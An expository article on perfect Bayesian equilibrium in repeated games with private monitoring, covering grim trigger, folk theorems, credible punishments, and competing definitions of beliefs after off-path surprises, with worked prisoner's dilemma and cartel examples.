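# Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in repeated games with private monitoring

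## Repeated games, deviations and what players can observe

A repeated game models a long-run relationship in which the same players play the same one-period game, the stage game, in every period. Each player can base his current action on what he has learned about the past. Economists use the model to study cartels, informal insurance and contracts that no court enforces, and biologists use it to study reciprocal altruism (Wolitzky 2024, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*). Its best-known lesson is that people who would cheat each other in a single meeting may cooperate in a long relationship, because each fears how the others will respond if he cheats.

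Fear of retaliation deters cheating only if somebody notices the cheating and is willing to respond to it. Under private monitoring, each player has evidence of what the others did that nobody else sees. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a standard for ruling out empty threats in such games. It requires every player to act in his own interest at every point, given sensible beliefs about what he has not seen.

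### The prisoner's dilemma, once and for ever

Ann and Bob each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). In each cell Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Ann plays D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, and raises the other's payoff by 2. If Ann and Bob meet only once, both defect and get 0, although each would get 1 if both cooperated. They also defect throughout if they agree to meet ten times. In the tenth meeting there is no later play to affect, so both defect. Their choices in the ninth then cannot change what happens in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. Cooperation therefore requires a relationship with no known last period.

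In an endless relationship the players need some way to add up payoffs. The usual device is a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, which is the weight that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to this period's. A low δ may mean impatience. It may also mean that the relationship is fragile, since, as Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, points out, one can read δ as the probability that there will be a next period at all. A player who receives u₀ now, u₁ next period and so on has the discounted average payoff

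(1 − δ)(u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor (1 − δ) only rescales payoffs. A player who gets 1 in every period has an average payoff of 1, so we can compare the value of a whole relationship directly with the entries in the table.

A player's private history is everything he has done and observed so far. His strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every private history he could have. This includes histories that cannot arise while everyone follows the agreed play, and these histories cause most of the difficulties in this subject.

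The simplest strategy that rewards cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until the first sign of defection, then defect for ever. Suppose that Ann and Bob see each other's actions and both use it. If Ann keeps cooperating she gets 1 in every period. If she defects she gets 2 once, and after that Bob defects for ever, so that she can do no better than 0. She has no reason to cheat exactly when

1 ≥ (1 − δ) × 2 + δ × 0, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

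Waiting before she cheats changes nothing, because the sum is the same from every period in which both have cooperated so far. She cooperates at δ = 0.8, where cheating is worth 0.4, and cheats at δ = 0.3, where it is worth 1.4. If δ is the probability of continuing, the threshold of 1/2 means the relationship lasts two periods on average.

Below the threshold, no strategy can sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium for δ < 1/2. In the standard version, this is because doing a favour lowers Ann's payoff by 1 today, while a favour from Bob tomorrow is worth only 2δ to her today, which is less than 1. A longer run of favours from Bob does not help, because he would want favours in return for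 those too.

### One deviation at a time

The calculation for Ann is a test for Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise his own payoff by a unilateral deviation, which means switching to another strategy while all the others keep theirs. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use grim trigger when δ ≥ 1/2. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to always defect, at any δ, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

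The range of outcomes that repetition can support depends on how hard the players can punish one another. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold him when he replies as well as he can. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0, because Bob can hold Ann to 0 by defecting but cannot push her lower if she defects too. No equilibrium of a one-shot or repeated game can give a player less than his minmax payoff, since he could secure that much by replying as well as he can in every period.

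The folk theorem is the converse result that every feasible payoff above the minmax level is an equilibrium payoff if the players are patient enough. A payoff is feasible if it is a weighted average of the cells in the table. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. For Ann and Bob, it covers all the payoff pairs inside a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1.5). Some of these pairs are quite unequal. If both cooperate three-quarters of the time and Ann defects against a cooperating Bob for the remaining quarter, she averages 1.25 and he averages 0.5, which is still better for him than the 0 he would get after deviating.

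Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for Nash equilibrium takes a few lines. Everyone plays his part in the agreed pattern until some player departs from it alone, and from then on the others hold that player to his minmax payoff for ever. Let v be his payoff from the agreement, d the most that he can grab in one period by breaking it, and m his minmax payoff. Where the agreement has everyone repeat the same actions, breaking it does not pay if

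v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δm, that is, if δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − m).

With d = 2, v = 1 and m = 0 this gives 1/2 again. In the proof, if two or more players deviate in the same period, everyone continues as though nobody had deviated. Ali concedes that this may look odd but explains that it does no harm, because a player considering a deviation assumes that nobody else will deviate.

The test for Nash equilibrium checks whether Ann would gain by cheating, taking Bob's whole plan as fixed, including his punishment of her. It doesn't check whether Bob would want to carry out the punishment, because he never has to if Ann behaves. Ali gives an example called "Destroy the World". Ann chooses U or D and Bob chooses L or R. If Bob plays L, then U gives each of them 5, while D gives Ann 6 and Bob 2. If Bob plays R, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets −10 whatever she does. Suppose Bob threatens to play R forever if Ann ever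 plays D. Cheating is then worth 6(1 − δ) to Ann, so she plays U whenever δ is at least 1/6, and the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. But if she does cheat, Bob's plan commits him to losing 10 in every later period, when he could get at least 2 by playing L.

The threat in grim trigger is credible in the prisoner's dilemma, at least when players can see each other's actions. If Ann is going to defect forever, Bob's best reply is also to defect forever, so punishing her is in his own interest. Subgame perfection, the usual refinement of Nash equilibrium, requires players to be willing to carry out their punishments.

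### Actions, prices and sales

So far Ann and Bob have seen everything. In general, each player sees a signal at the end of each period, and the actions of all the players determine how likely each signal is. Wolitzky divides monitoring into perfect, public and private.

Under perfect monitoring, the signal is the list of actions. Public tenders are close to this case, because officials open the sealed bids in front of everyone and announce each bidder's name and price. If a firm undercuts an agreed price, the others see it immediately. All the firms have the same record of the past, and each knows that the others have it.

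Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of their actions. The standard example is *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), in which several firms agree to restrict their output to keep the price up. No firm sees a rival's output, but all see the market price, which depends on total output and random swings in demand. Whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger price, the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before colluding again. In one illustration, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of weeks of collusion and competition then lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s.

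In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that a low price is always caused by weak demand. They all punish low prices anyway. Green and Porter explain that if firms overlooked low prices, each would have reason to overproduce in normal times. No single firm gains by sitting out the price war, because competing is its best reply once its rivals have gone back to competing. This relies on the price being common knowledge, so that each firm knows when the others will start competing.

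Noise lowers payoffs even when both players see the same signal. Suppose that Ann and Bob both see one signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one of them defects. By an adaptation of Wolitzky's calculation to the standard payoffs, grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ(2 × 0.9 − 0.5) ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.77. A bad signal eventually occurs by chance and ends cooperation for good, and the average payoff falls towards 0 as δ approaches 1. The players do better if they end cooperation only with some probability after a bad signal, using a random draw that both can see. Cheating gains a player 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4, so the expected loss from a bad signal must be 2.5 to deter it. Players who cooperate still get a bad signal with probability 0.1, so each loses 0.25 per period on average. The best such scheme therefore gives each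 of them 0.75, however patient they are.

Private monitoring is the general case, in which each player sees a signal that the others do not. The classic example comes from Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), in which sellers have agreed on a high price and each can secretly undercut it. A seller cannot see his rivals' prices, but he sees his own sales, which can fall because a rival cut prices or by chance. Suppose a seller has ten regular customers, each of whom returns with probability 0.9. He expects to lose one per round, and he will lose two or more in about 26 per cent of rounds even if every rival is honest. In *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016), a seller in this position waits and averages his sales over many weeks, since a hasty accusation could set off a costly price war. The more his sales vary, the longer he has to wait.

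Later theorists simplified the example to sellers who see only their own sales. Stigler's sellers can also tell which rival has gained the customers they lost, so Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) describe his setting as one of private prices and public quantities. His sellers can pool what they know as well. With ten sellers, a hundred buyers and the same 0.9 rate of return, Stigler calculates that a secret price-cutter can raise his sales by about 50 per cent without arousing suspicion if each rival judges alone, but by just under 29 per cent if all nine compare figures.

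Firms that do not compare sales figures may reach different conclusions from the same events. *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) describes how firms with low sales may suspect a price cut while the others suspect nothing. According to *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001), this lack of common information makes this class of games much harder than games with a public signal.

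### Noise, correlation and talk

Private evidence can be reliable but incomplete. In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players on a network who see only their neighbours' moves. A player who sees a neighbour defect knows that the defection happened but is unsure what everyone else has seen.

Stigler's sellers are in the opposite position, because a bad week doesn't prove that a rival deviated. Formally, this condition is full support, which means that every signal has positive probability whatever the players do. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive a private signal of the other's action that is wrong with probability ε = 0.1. Bob's cooperation then looks like defection to Ann one time in ten, and his defection looks like cooperation just as often, so no signal can prove to her that he defected.

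The joint distribution of the two signals also matters. The signals are conditionally independent if, given the actions, one player's signal carries no information about the other's, so that the probability of the pair (y₁, y₂) given the actions a is p₁(y₁ | a) × p₂(y₂ | a). Suppose Ann and Bob both cooperate and ε = 0.1. Under conditional independence, both see good signals with probability 0.81, exactly one sees a bad signal with probability 0.18, and both see bad signals with probability 0.01. With a public signal that is wrong equally often, both would see a good signal with probability 0.9 and both would see a bad one with probability 0.1. Ann would then know from her own bad signal that Bob had seen the same. Under conditional independence, if she is sure that both cooperated, she learns nothing about his signal from her own, and she should still think it 90 per cent likely that he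 saw a good one.

Players could tell each other what they have observed through cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell 1987) defines as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Such a message affects payoffs only if somebody acts on it. There is always a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information (Wolitzky 2024, *Cheap Talk*). *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) rejects both the view that talk generally brings about efficient outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. Whether a player tells the truth depends on what he stands to gain from the listener's response. Stigler had already seen this difficulty in his own setting, where a seller who pools figures with the others may himself be the one secretly cutting prices.

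Suppose Ann is again playing the prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger and receives a bad private signal. She is supposed to defect from then on. But Bob very probably saw nothing wrong and intends to keep cooperating, and if Ann is confident that he has followed his strategy, she must also think that her signal was mistaken. Every punishment scheme based on private evidence raises the same question of whether the player who is supposed to punish will want to do so after seeing the evidence.

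## Making punishers willing when every action is seen

Under grim trigger with perfect monitoring, the punisher gives up nothing by punishing. Harsher punishments usually require him to give up some of his own payoff, so he may prefer not to punish, even if he saw the offence himself.

Suppose Ann and Bob have a third action, P. A player who uses P does the other no favour, as with D, and also gives up 1 to take 2 away from the other.

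| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D | Bob plays P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays C** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | −3, 1 |
| **Ann plays D** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Ann plays P** | 1, −3 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

Whatever Bob does, D gives Ann 1 more than either C or P, so in a single meeting both players still defect. But if Bob plays P, the best Ann can do is play D and get −2, so her minmax payoff falls from 0 to −2.

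### A threat that Bob would not carry out

Suppose both players plan to cooperate until one of them departs from cooperation, after which the other plays P for ever and the offender plays D. If Ann defects, she gets 2 once and −2 in every later period. She has no reason to defect when

1 ≥ (1 − δ) × 2 + δ × (−2), that is, when δ ≥ 1/4.

At δ = 0.3 defecting is worth 0.8 to her, whereas under grim trigger it would be worth 1.4. No other plan can sustain constant cooperation when δ is below 1/4, since nobody can push her payoff below −2.

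These plans form a Nash equilibrium, but they are not subgame perfect. If Ann defects, the plans require Bob to play P against her D forever, which gives him −1 a period. He would play D instead, because that gives him 0 a period and he faces no punishment for switching.

The players could agree that a punisher who stops becomes the target. Bob then gets −1 if he keeps punishing. If he stops, he gets 0 today and −2 in every later period, an average of −2δ, so he keeps punishing if δ ≥ 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, prove that swapping roles in this way works for patient players whenever punishing is better than being punished and the punishment does not involve randomising. In this game it adds little, because grim trigger already sustains cooperation when δ ≥ 1/2.

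Swapping roles fails if punishing hurts more than being punished. In their 1986 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which a punisher gets −2 a period while his target gets 0. To keep him punishing, the others must threaten him with a longer punishment than the one he is inflicting. Whoever inflicts that punishment must face a still longer one, and so on. Without discounting, this sequence of threats works, as Aumann and Shapley and, separately, Rubinstein had shown in the 1970s. With discounting, a very long punishment is not much worse than a long one, because distant periods count for little. Each successive threat requires a higher δ, and the required values approach 1, so no δ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

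### Punishing together and then stopping

Under a better plan, both players play P for one period after any departure from cooperation, each receiving a payoff of −3, and then cooperate again. If either fails to play P when he should, both play P in the next period instead of cooperating. The offender takes part in the punishment because that is the quickest way to end it.

There are two temptations to check. A player who defects during cooperation gets 2 instead of 1 today and −3 instead of 1 tomorrow. A player who is supposed to play P can play D instead, which gives him −2 instead of −3 today, and again −3 instead of 1 tomorrow. In both cases he gains 1 now and loses 4 a period later, so he resists if

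4δ ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/4.

The punishment is credible at the same δ at which it deters. From its first period, it is worth (1 − δ)(−3) + δ = −3 + 4δ to each player. At δ = 1/4 this is −2, the minmax payoff, so the repaired plan is as harsh there as P for ever. The 1990 paper contains a general version of this result. If, at a given δ, each player has some subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives him exactly his minmax payoff, then Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection allow the same payoffs at that δ, because the players can take any Nash equilibrium and replace its empty threats with these credible ones.

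Players will go through with a punishment only if it is short enough. With δ = 0.3, one period of mutual P is worth −1.8, but two periods are worth −3 + 4 × 0.09 = −2.64, so a player would rather play D for ever and get at least −2. More patient players can go through longer punishments, up to thirteen periods at δ = 0.9. Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 theorem for two players uses strategies in which both players minmax each other for a set number of periods after any deviation, restart the count if anyone deviates again, and then return to the agreed play. They prove that, if δ is high enough, some length is both long enough to deter cheating and short enough for the players to go through with it. Every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax level is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff.

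In the game with P, this includes some very bad outcomes. If Ann and Bob start in the punishment period at δ = 0.3, each gets −1.8 on average, although each would get 0 if both always defected.

### Why one deviation at a time is enough

The checks above considered only a player who departs from his plan once and then returns to it. The one-shot deviation principle makes it unnecessary to check patterns of repeated departures. Under perfect monitoring, strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if no player, after any history, can gain by changing his action in that one period and then returning to his strategy. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the principle to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming.

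To prove this, suppose that some complicated deviation raises a player's payoff. Because he discounts the future, what he does after some distant date T can add only a tiny amount, so he must still gain if he deviates only before T. If the last of these remaining deviations is profitable from that period on, it is the single profitable deviation we need. If it isn't, he can drop it without loss, and the same argument applies to the deviation before it. Working backwards, he must eventually reach a single profitable deviation, since otherwise he could drop every deviation and still gain, which is impossible.

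The single-deviation principle depends on discounting here. For example, a person might get 1 if she says yes every day forever and 0 if she ever says no. If she always says no, she cannot do better by saying yes on a single day, even though saying yes every day would give her 1. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, states the requirement as continuity at infinity, meaning that differences in the distant future have a negligible effect on payoffs. He adds that versions of the principle exist for games in which players do not observe each other's actions.

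The principle also shows that tit-for-tat, in which each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last action, is not credible. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it is a Nash equilibrium for both to play it when δ ≥ 1/2. But suppose Bob has just defected while Ann cooperated. If both now follow tit-for-tat, Ann defects while Bob cooperates, and they alternate these roles from then on, which gives her (2 − δ)/(1 + δ) on average. If she instead cooperates this once, both cooperate from then on and she gets 1. She therefore does better by not retaliating at any δ above 1/2. At δ = 0.8, for example, retaliating gives her only 0.67.

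### Three phases for three or more players

Mutual punishment doesn't extend to larger groups, because there may be no set of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore separate the offender from the punishers. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have an agreement and Carol breaks it.

1. In the phase of agreed play, everyone follows the agreement until one player departs from it alone.
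2. In the punishment phase, Ann and Bob hold Carol to her minmax payoff for a fixed number of periods, long enough to wipe out what she gained.
3. In the reward phase, which lasts for ever, Carol gets less than she had under the agreement but more than her minmax payoff. Ann and Bob each get a bonus on top of what they would have got in this phase if they had been the offender.

If one player alone deviates from the punishment or reward phase, a new punishment phase begins with that player as its target. A given player's punishment is the same whatever he did and whenever he did it. In *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, Abreu (1988) calls such strategies simple. They consist of an initial path and punishment paths for deviations, including deviations from earlier punishments. With discounting, as Fudenberg and Maskin note, nothing is lost by using only simple punishments,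 so punishments do not need to escalate.

Carol has no reason to resist during the punishment phase, because she is already making her best reply and deviating would only delay the reward phase. Bob's position is harder. Suppose that everyone's minmax payoff is 0, that payoffs in a single period range from −1 to 2, that an offender gets 1 per period in the reward phase after his own punishment, and that Bob gets −1 per period while punishing Carol. With these numbers, Ali's condition requires the punishment to last at least four periods. If Bob punishes Carol for four periods, he gets −1 in each and then 1 plus his bonus in every later period. If he refuses at the start, he gets at most 2 in that period, 0 for the next four while the others punish him, and 1 in every period after that.

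Without a bonus, Bob may refuse to punish at every δ below 1, because refusing can give him more now and leads to the same payoffs in the end. With a bonus of 0.1, he is willing to punish once δ reaches about 0.982. Punishing lowers his payoff for four periods, but the bonus lasts forever, so even a small bonus is enough if he is patient.

### Rewarding the punishers without rewarding the target

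The bonus must go to Ann and Bob and not to Carol, and in some games this is impossible. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example with three players who each choose between two options. All three get 1 if they choose the same option, and otherwise they all get 0. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives anyone less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

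However the three players randomise, at least two of them each put probability at least 1/2 on the same option. The remaining player can choose that option too and get at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 today. Let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Since that player also gets at least w afterwards, and all three always get the same payoff, w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4. Payoffs between 0 and 1/4 are Nash equilibrium payoffs for patient players, but the threats that support them are not credible, because anyone who punishes another player lowers his own payoff equally.

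Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such games with a condition called full dimensionality: the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. In the example, the three players' payoffs always lie on a single line. Full dimensionality makes it possible to raise or lower each player's payoff separately. Under this condition, they prove the folk theorem for subgame perfection with any number of players, though two-player games do not need it.

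Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, show that a weaker condition is enough. No two players may have equivalent payoffs, meaning that one player's payoff is just a rescaled version of the other's. Three players dividing a fixed sum satisfy this condition, although their payoffs have only two dimensions. It is enough because the players only have to deter one person at a time. To deter Bob from refusing to punish Carol, there must be an outcome that is worse for him than the one that follows her punishment. If his payoffs always rise and fall with hers, such an outcome may not exist. Abreu and colleagues prove that the weaker condition is also necessary in games where no two players can be minmaxed at once. They also explain how to fix a minor error in the 1986 construction, which overlooked target payoffs on the lower edge of the feasible set.

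### Punishers who have to randomise

Sometimes a punisher can hold his target to the minmax payoff only by being unpredictable. Suppose Ann gets 1 if she guesses which of two actions Bob is taking and 0 if she guesses wrong. If Bob chooses each action with probability 1/2, he holds her to 1/2, but if she knows what he will do, she gets 1. The other players see which action he took, but not the probabilities he used. If one action gives him 0.5 more than the other, he will want to take it every time.

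Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by making Bob's later payoff depend on the actions he took during the punishment. In its last period, for example, he is indifferent between the two actions if the better-paid one lowers his average payoff in the reward phase by

0.5 × (1 − δ)/δ,

which is about 0.056 at δ = 0.9 and 0.005 at δ = 0.99. He then has no reason not to randomise as planned. The adjustment shrinks as players become more patient, so it fits within the bonus. If he takes an action that he should never take at all, the others see it and punish him.

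The formula works only for one value of δ. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study strategies that remain in equilibrium at every δ above some level, as they must if nobody knows exactly how patient the players are. They prove that a punisher can then randomise only between actions that give him the same payoff in the current period. In one of their examples, this restriction raises the lowest payoff to which a player can be held from 1/2 to 3/4. If the punisher did not randomise at all, the lowest would be 1. A folk theorem still holds, but only for payoffs above this higher minimum.

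### What the players have to know

Fudenberg and Maskin's construction relies on perfect monitoring in two ways. Everyone must know who deviated, because the punishment and the later division of rewards depend on who it was. Everyone must also know which phase they are in, so that Bob can expect Ann to join him in punishing Carol and to stop when he does. The two-player plan with P requires only that the players agree on the phase, since both punish in the same way whoever cheated.

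On a network where players see only their neighbours, Benso keeps the punishment and reward phases but has to add a way for players to learn who deviated. When private signals are noisy and conditionally independent, players may no longer share a common phase, because a player following a pure strategy cannot tell whether his opponent is supposed to be punishing or rewarding him, as Cavounidis and colleagues explain.

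## From subgame perfection to perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Subgame perfection rules out empty threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in what remains of the game after each history. This works only if all the players know which history they have reached. A subgame must therefore start from a single point and include every situation that a player cannot tell apart from one already in it. Under perfect monitoring a new subgame starts in every period, but under private monitoring the only subgame is usually the whole game.

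### Why the subgames disappear

Suppose Ann and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy private signals. After one period Ann has one of four private histories, because she has played C or D and has seen a good or a bad signal. Bob also has one of four, so there are sixteen combinations. In one of these, both cooperated and both saw good signals. Ann cannot tell which of the four histories Bob has, so a subgame that contains this combination must also contain the other three in which her own history is the same. In each of these four combinations, Bob cannot tell which history Ann has, so the subgame must contain all sixteen. It must therefore begin at the start of the game, which is the only point that leads to all of them.

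Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, point out that repeated games with imperfect monitoring in general have only one subgame, because each player knows his own past actions but not those of the others. Subgame perfection is then the same as Nash equilibrium, so it does not rule out empty threats.

Very little private information is enough to cause this. Under perfect monitoring, Bob's plan to answer a defection by playing the costly action P for ever was part of a Nash equilibrium but was not subgame perfect. Now suppose that Ann and Bob still see each other's actions, but each privately tosses a coin before the first period. The coins affect nothing, but neither player ever learns how the other's fell. No later history is therefore common knowledge, so Bob's plan passes the test of subgame perfection, even though he is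 no more willing to carry it out than before.

### Beliefs and sequential rationality

The remedy is to test each player's plan against what that player knows and believes. An information set is a set of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. In a repeated game, each of Ann's private histories corresponds to one information set, which pairs her history with every history Bob might have. A system of beliefs μ assigns probabilities to the histories in each information set. The strategies σ and the beliefs μ together form an assessment. Bonanno (2010) explains in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* that μ represents what the players think has already happened, and σ what they expect to happen next.

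Let W(h_A, h_B) be Ann's average payoff from now on if her history is h_A, Bob's is h_B and both follow σ. If the strategies prescribe the actions a at these histories, and the signals y then occur with probability p(y | a),

W(h_A, h_B) = (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ p(y | a) W(h′_A, h′_B),

where h′_A and h′_B are the old histories with the new actions and signals added. Since Ann does not know Bob's history, her plan is worth

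V(h_A) = Σ μ(h_B | h_A) W(h_A, h_B)

to her, where the sum runs over all the histories that Bob might have. An assessment is sequentially rational if, at every private history of every player, no other strategy would give that player a higher V while the others keep to theirs.

This rules out Bob's threat in the game with the coins. After Ann defects, his information set contains two histories, one for each side of her coin. P is worse for him than D in both, so it is worse whatever he believes about her coin.

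Beliefs usually do matter. At a history h_A with positive probability, Bayes' rule gives the belief μ(h_B | h_A) as the joint probability of h_A and h_B divided by the probability of h_A. If h_A has probability zero, this ratio is undefined. According to *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026), all definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) require sequential rationality and Bayes' rule on the path of play, but they differ over what a player may believe off it.

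### What a player may believe after a surprise

Weak PBE puts no restriction on beliefs off the equilibrium path. *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez, 2010) uses a small game to show how permissive this makes the concept. Ann can stay out, which gives her 1 and Bob 2, or she can go in. If she goes in, she chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right without seeing which she chose.

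| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays up** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann plays down** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

Down is better for Ann whatever Bob does, and Bob's best reply to down is left. Everybody can see whether she has gone in, so a subgame starts when she does, and its only equilibrium gives her 2. However, there is also a weak PBE in which she stays out. Her strategy is to play down if she goes in, but Bob plans to play right because he would believe that she had played up. Going in would then give her only 1, which is no better than staying out. Weak PBE allows Bob's belief to contradict Ann's strategy because he never has to move. A weak PBE therefore need not even be subgame perfect.

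Many economists define PBE by adding that players should apply Bayes' rule "whenever possible". González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez argue that this phrase is too imprecise. In essence, their example has Ann move first, then Bob, who sees what she did. Carol hears an alarm if at least one of them departs from the agreed strategies. She has good reason to rule out that both departed, because Bob's strategy was to carry on as agreed even if Ann departed. But since the alarm has probability zero under those strategies, one could argue that Bayes' rule does not apply and that Carol may believe anything.

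González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez prefer the stricter reading but doubt that a general definition based on it would be easy to use, so they propose a simpler one, called simple PBE. It requires the conditions of weak PBE to hold again from every information set after which the rest of the game is self-contained, meaning that no later information set mixes situations that follow from it with situations that do not. Simple PBE implies subgame perfection but still lets Carol believe that both departed. With noisy private signals, it adds nothing after the first period, because the rest of the game is not self-contained after any later information set, for the same reason that no subgame starts there.

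Merotto and Wolitzky do write down a version of the stricter reading. They require the players' beliefs to come from a common conditional probability system, which gives the probability of every event conditional on every other, including events that should never happen. These probabilities must obey the chain rule

P(A | C) = P(A | B) × P(B | C)

whenever A is part of B and B is part of C. For Carol, the probability that both departed, given the alarm, is the probability that both departed given that Ann did, multiplied by the probability that Ann did given the alarm. Bob's strategy makes the first of these zero, so the product is zero.

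Constructing a whole conditional probability system takes a lot of work. Merotto and Wolitzky prove that it is enough to attach a rank and a probability to each point in the game. Points that can occur under the equilibrium strategies have rank 0, and a player considers a higher rank only when he has ruled out all the lower ones. In Carol's case, a departure by Ann alone and a departure by Bob alone could have rank 1, with probabilities of, say, 0.7 and 0.3. A departure by both would have rank 2, so she would ignore it.

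Bonanno had based a similar definition on the theory of belief revision. He orders histories by plausibility. An action that the strategies prescribe leaves a history as plausible as before, and any other action makes it less plausible. Among the histories a player cannot tell apart, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible ones and applies Bayes' rule to them. Bonanno proves that his version of PBE is stronger than subgame perfection and weaker than sequential equilibrium.

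### Whether one player's mistake reflects on another

None of these conditions determines whether Carol should revise her beliefs about Ann when Bob does something unexpected. In 1991 Fudenberg and Tirole introduced the condition "no signaling what you don't know". A player's deviation may change beliefs about things he knew, but not about things that neither he nor the person forming the belief could have known.

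An example from Watson (2025), *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows what the condition excludes, and it can be read as a sale. A product works with probability 1/2, and the seller does not know whether it does. She chooses a test, and the buyer sees the test and its result. Buying gives him 1 if the product works and −2 if it does not. With a perfect test, she sells half the time. She would do better with a lenient test that passes every working product and half of the faulty ones. A product that passes then works with probability 2/3, just enough for him to buy, so she sells three-quarters of the time. Yet there is a weak PBE in which she chooses the perfect test because the buyer would take the choice of a lenient one as proof that the product is faulty. Her choice cannot be evidence of a fault, since she does not know whether the product works.

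Fudenberg and Tirole defined PBE mainly for games in which players observe all actions and start with independent private information. Games with private monitoring fall outside that class because actions are hidden. Watson proposes a condition for general games, called plain consistency. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob has taken one of three actions, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that Carol, independently of Bob, is certain to cooperate. Ann then learns that Carol defected and that Bob did not take the third action. This news as a whole had probability zero, so Ann cannot apply Bayes' rule to it. Under plain consistency, she still applies the rule to Bob alone, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for his first action and 0.375 for his second. Watson lets the analyst decide how widely to impose the condition and proves that imposing it moderately implies subgame perfection. The condition also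 applies to games with infinitely many actions, for which sequential equilibrium has no standard definition.

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, from 1982, is defined using strategies in which every action has positive probability, as though the players sometimes made mistakes. These mistakes are independent across information sets. Every history then has positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives beliefs everywhere. If the strategies approach σ and the beliefs approach μ as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero, the assessment (σ, μ) is consistent. A consistent assessment that is also sequentially rational is a sequential equilibrium. Every finite game in which players remember what they knew and did has a sequential equilibrium, but a suitable sequence of mistakes can be hard to find, and Merotto and Wolitzky see no clear reason why mistakes should always be independent.

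They illustrate the disagreement with a game between three firms, run here by Ann, Bob and Carol. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5, and a firm that does not invest earns 0. Ann and Bob decide at the same time, and Carol decides after seeing Bob's decision but not Ann's. Suppose all three plan to invest, which gives each of them 1.5, but Carol sees that Bob has not invested. If she invests, she earns 0.5 if Ann has invested and loses 0.5 if Ann has not. She therefore invests only if she thinks it at least 50 per cent likely that Ann did.

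In a sequential equilibrium, Carol must remain certain that Ann invested, even after learning that Bob did not. If Ann and Bob each fail to invest by mistake, independently and with probability ε, the probability that Ann failed given that Bob did is still ε, which goes to zero. Carol therefore invests. With a common conditional probability system, she may suspect that a shock has hit both other firms, and so stay out.

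This does not change the outcome of the original game, because Bob earns 0 by staying out whatever Carol does. It would matter if Carol could punish Bob by not investing. Suppose Bob earns 2 by staying out if Carol still invests, and 0 if she does not. In a sequential equilibrium Carol would still invest, so Bob would stay out to earn 2 instead of 1.5, and the plan fails. If Carol may conclude that Ann has stayed out too, her threat not to invest is credible, and all three invest.

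| Definition | Restriction on beliefs after a surprise | May Carol conclude that Ann stayed out? | Implies subgame perfection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PBE | None | Yes | No |
| Simple PBE (González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez) | Weak PBE again wherever the rest of the game is self-contained | Yes | Yes |
| Plausibility order (Bonanno) | Only the most plausible histories, with Bayes' rule among them | Yes | Yes |
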